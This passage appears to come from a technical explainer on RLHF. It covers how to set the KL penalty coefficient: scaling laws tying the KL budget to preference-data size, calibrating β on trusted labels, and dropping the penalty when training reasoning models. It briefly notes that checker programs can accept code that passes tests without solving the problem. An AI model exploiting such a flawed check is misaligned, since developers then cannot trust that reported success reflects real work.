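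Adaptive control is now the less common choice. The original version of PPO had a variant that doubled or halved its coefficient to keep the KL divergence near a target, but Lambert reports that practice has moved back to a small fixed β or none, and that TRL, a widely used training library, has deleted its adaptive controller. A developer who uses a controller must still choose the KL budget K. The worst-case formula β = s/√(2K) also takes K as given, and it requires the spread s of the reward model's errors.

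### How the budget should grow with the data

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a budget from the number of comparisons M behind the reward model. They find that the best achievable gain in gold reward grows in proportion to

√min(log M, K).

Once K exceeds roughly log M, a larger budget brings no further gain, so the budget should grow like log M.

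They prove this in a simplified world with a large stock of possible responses, whose gold rewards are independent draws from a bell curve with spread σ. Each response suits a given prompt with probability p. The developer chooses M pairs of responses to compare before knowing the prompt or the rewards, and the reference policy knows nothing about the rewards. For any policy that uses the comparisons and stays within the budget, they show that

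gain ≤ σ√(2 min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

The K part is the square-root ceiling that applies to any policy with Gaussian rewards. The M part comes from counting the compared responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and on average at most 2pM of them suit the prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so choosing an uncompared response gains nothing on average. A policy can therefore do no better than pick the best of the compared responses.

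The expected best of N Gaussian draws grows slowly with N. If draws are measured from their mean, then for any positive t, exp(t × best) is at most the sum of exp(t × draw) over all N draws, and the expected value of that sum is N exp(t²σ²/2). Taking logarithms shows that the expected best draw is at most (log N)/t + tσ²/2 above the mean. The t that minimises this bound gives σ√(2 log N), the bound above with N in place of 1 + 2pM.

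To show that a policy can come close to this ceiling, they pick about √(2M) responses and compare every pair, which takes at most M comparisons and reveals the full ranking. The policy draws about e^K suitable responses at random from this set and returns the best. Its gain approaches σ√(2 min(K, log(p√(2M)))) when both the budget and the data are large. Since the logarithm of √M is half the logarithm of M, this gain falls short of the ceiling by a factor of at most about √2. With noisy labels, ranking the responses by their share of wins gives the same law but needs more data.

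The penalty should therefore weaken only modestly as the preference data grows. If p is 1, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, a 500-fold increase, raises the ceiling by 37%, from 3.8σ to 5.2σ. Each doubling of the data justifies only 0.7 nats of extra KL budget. For Gaussian proxy rewards with a fixed spread, the matching β would fall by about 27% over the whole range. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* made a larger cut, 35%, when it lowered β from 0.05 to 0.0325 for its larger reward models.

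The theorem doesn't give a number for K, however. The parameter p represents how well comparisons made for some prompts carry over to others, and nobody knows its value for a real reward model. With 300,000 comparisons and p equal to 1, the lower and upper results put the useful limit between 6.7 and 13.3 nats. If only one response in a thousand suits a given prompt, the upper result falls to 6.4 nats and the lower one becomes uninformative.

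In the model of Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, the proxy is the average gold reward of each response given the data, so any policy's expected proxy reward equals its expected gold reward. A budget that is too large is therefore wasted but does no harm. They warn that a budget growing faster than log M risks over-optimisation, but that risk doesn't arise in their model. Their theorem explains why gains level off, but a fall in gold reward must come from a flaw in the proxy that the model leaves out.

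They used a 70-billion-parameter Nemotron reward model as the gold model and trained Qwen3 proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and formed 300 pairs per prompt. They varied M from 600 to 300,000 by changing the number of prompts, keeping 300 comparisons for each. They then drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, selected among them by best-of-n or reweighted them with the Gibbs formula, and recorded the highest average gold reward for each proxy.

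They fitted a curve of the form a + b·f(M) to these peaks, trying four functions f. The table gives the share of variance that each one explained for the smallest proxy under best-of-n:

| Function of M | Labels without noise | Noisy labels |
|---|---|---|
| √log M | 99.2% | 95.1% |
| log M | 99.0% | 95.4% |
| √M | 80.3% | 77.5% |
| M | 57.1% | 53.7% |

The results for Gibbs reweighting were almost the same. In the noisy condition, about a third of the labels differed from the noiseless ones. The experiment clearly rules out growth in proportion to M or √M. It barely distinguishes log M from √(log M), because the two are almost linearly related over this range, but √(log M) fit significantly better for the two larger proxies with noiseless labels. The law also held although the gold rewards weren't quite Gaussian. On the four prompts the paper examines, the distribution of gold rewards had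 a longer tail for bad responses than for good ones.

These fits describe the height of the peak, but the advice about K depends on its position. The paper doesn't fit the best budget against log M, which is the relation a developer would want to know. The tests also stop at a divergence of about 8 nats for best-of-n, and they involve no policy training or human labels. PPO can need far more divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so a budget in nats that suits best-of-n may be much too small for PPO.

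### Calibrating on trusted labels

A small set of trusted scores can locate the peak directly. One way is to train a model at each of several coefficients and have people judge the results, as the InstructGPT team did. This measures what the developer cares about, using the trained models' own responses, but it needs a training run for each β. The judgements are also noisy. With 400 comparisons, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is 2.5 percentage points, which is too large to distinguish two coefficients whose win rates differ by one or two points.

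The cheaper method scores responses from the reference policy once and reweights them for every β, looking for the point where the covariance between proxy and gold reward reaches zero. Suppose a developer has eight responses to one prompt:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Gold reward | −1 | −0.4 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 |

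Weighting each response by exp(r/β) gives these estimates:

| β | Mean gold reward | Cov(g, r) | Weight on response 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ | 0.11 | 0.44 | 12.5% |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.11 | 38% |
| 0.68 | 0.43 | 0.00 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | −0.06 | 63% |

The estimated best coefficient is 0.68, but half of the weight at that value is on one response. If that response's gold score were 0.7 instead of 0.2, the estimate would fall to 0.37. If the score were 1, the gold reward would never fall as β decreased, and the best β would be zero. The peak is fairly flat, so moderate errors in β reduce the gold reward only a little. Using 0.37 when the true score was 0.2 would give a mean gold reward of 0.36 instead of 0.43.

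The noise grows quickly as β falls. If proxy rewards are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, a thousand weighted responses are about as informative as 18 equally weighted ones at β = 0.5, and less informative than a single one at β = 0.33. Averaging over many prompts helps, since each prompt gives its own estimate of the covariance, but it can't make up for responses too rare to appear in the sample. A sensible procedure would use reweighting to find a rough value, train there, and then use the remaining labels on the trained model's own output.

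Khalaf and colleagues designed HedgeTune for this one-time calibration. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, extend it by tuning the reference policy as well. They sample from

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^a × exp(ηr(x, y)),

where η is the inverse temperature, 1/β. Setting a to 1 gives the Gibbs policy. A larger a favours the reference policy's most likely responses, and a = 0 ignores the reference altogether. Their algorithm collects several candidate responses to each calibration prompt, scores them with the gold reward, and adjusts a and η by gradient ascent on the weighted average of those scores. It can also subtract a small penalty on large weights, because when a proxy is very accurate the best η may be infinite.

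The test used multiple-choice science questions with pictures, 200 for calibration and 4,041 for evaluation. The reference model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, answered 63.4% correctly when sampled and 66.1% when it always gave its most likely answer. The proxies were artificial reward models that picked the right answer at a chosen rate. When a was fixed at 1 and η could not be negative, the best η fell to zero once the proxy's accuracy dropped to 40%, about the level of random guessing. An η of zero means an infinite β, which is the correct setting for a worthless reward. Without these restrictions, η became negative for still worse proxies, because a reward model that is reliably wrong also carries information.

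In a second test, on school maths problems, the scores came from four language models, and the algorithm chose a weight for each. When Gemma 3 wrote the candidates, choosing the one with the highest combined score raised accuracy from 43.7% to 62.8%, compared with 59.4% for the strongest form of best-of-n. With Phi-3.5, the best of the four models, the same method reached 84.3% and best-of-n 84.5%. A calibrated weight helps most when the available scores differ in quality, and does little when the model that writes the candidates is already the best judge of them.

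Both tests had exact answers, so trusted labels were easy to obtain. For open-ended requests, people or a stronger model have to supply the labels, and their mistakes carry over into the calibration. If the trusted labellers favour summaries that copy sentences from the source, as Ziegler and colleagues' labellers did, a sweep will select the coefficient that yields the most copying.

Tuning β may also be a poor use of good labels. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) compared ordinary PPO at several coefficients with a method that retrains the reward model as the policy changes. Choosing the best β improved PPO's gold score, but PPO still had a lower peak gold score and earned less reward at a given divergence than the corrected method, which used an untuned default β of 0.05.

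### Training without a KL term

Many developers of reasoning models have dropped the penalty. Lambert reports that they did so to help the models learn, and quotes the GLM-5 team as wanting to speed up improvement.

Checkable rewards remove the main argument for the penalty. If a program correctly identifies right answers, the proxy and gold rewards are the same for correctness, so lowering β raises the pass rate of the Gibbs policy all the way to 100%, with no turning point to avoid. Programs can still make mistakes, for instance by accepting code that passes the tests without solving the problem, but such flaws are usually easier to find and fix than those of a learned reward model.

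The penalty can also be very large for long answers. Suppose a model learns to write 5,000-token solutions with an average log-ratio of 0.03 nats per token, or 150 nats in total. At β = 0.05, the penalty is 7.5 points, while a correct answer earns only 1, so the model would score higher by staying at the reference policy and failing. In principle, it could succeed with far less divergence. If the reference solves the problem once in 1,000 attempts, a policy that keeps only those successes has a divergence of 6.9 nats and a penalty of 0.35 points. But training also changes wording and habits that don't affect correctness, and any long solution incurs a large penalty if the reference model seldom reasons at length.

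Leaving out the penalty also saves computation. *Baichuan 2*'s PPO setup needs four models: the policy, the reference, the reward model and a critic that estimates values. The reference is unnecessary when β = 0, and so is the reward model if a program checks the answers instead.

The drawback of setting β = 0 is that nothing in the objective protects the model's other abilities. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the objective then depends only on expected reward and no longer refers to the starting model, which allows catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities. A model could become better at maths while its prose deteriorates, and a maths checker would not detect the change.

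Several features of the training itself limit this drift. With pass/fail rewards, a group of responses that all pass gives GRPO no reward gradient, so the reward stops driving updates on a prompt once the model reliably solves it. But a learned reward model almost never gives two responses exactly the same score, and GRPO's normalisation magnifies even tiny differences, so the reward keeps changing the policy after the responses have stopped getting better.

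Lambert describes work by Shenfeld and colleagues, who found that among the many policies that solve a new task, reinforcement learning tends to reach ones close to the original model. In their experiments, the divergence between the original and trained models on the new task explained 96% of the variation in how much the model forgot of earlier tasks. They attributed reinforcement learning's advantage over supervised fine-tuning to its use of the model's own outputs. The tendency to stay close to the original fits the Gibbs formula. As β falls to zero, the Gibbs policy approaches the policy with the smallest KL divergence from the reference among all those that always pass. Without the penalty, real training isn't guaranteed to find that policy.

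A run can still go well without a penalty. Lambert shows one that trained OLMo 2, an open 7-billion-parameter model, using GRPO with β = 0 for about a million episodes. The verifiable reward increased, while the divergence from the starting model rose at first and then fluctuated.

For models that use tools over many turns, the more urgent problem is now the gap between the model being updated and the slightly different one that generated the responses. It arises because long tasks may still be running when the weights change, and because the generation software computes probabilities slightly differently from the training software. Lambert reports that instability in TMax grew beyond ten turns and was absent below five. One remedy, DPPO, estimates how much the two models' probabilities for each token differ and ignores the token if the difference is too large. GLM-5 and Kimi use similar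 filters. These filters keep each update reliable, but many small updates can still move a model far from where it started.

The TMax team also found that a small reference penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and they chose β = 0. By contrast, in the InstructGPT sweep, which used a learned reward, people rated the model trained with β = 0 poorly, even though its training also mixed in ordinary pretraining text to preserve the model's other abilities.
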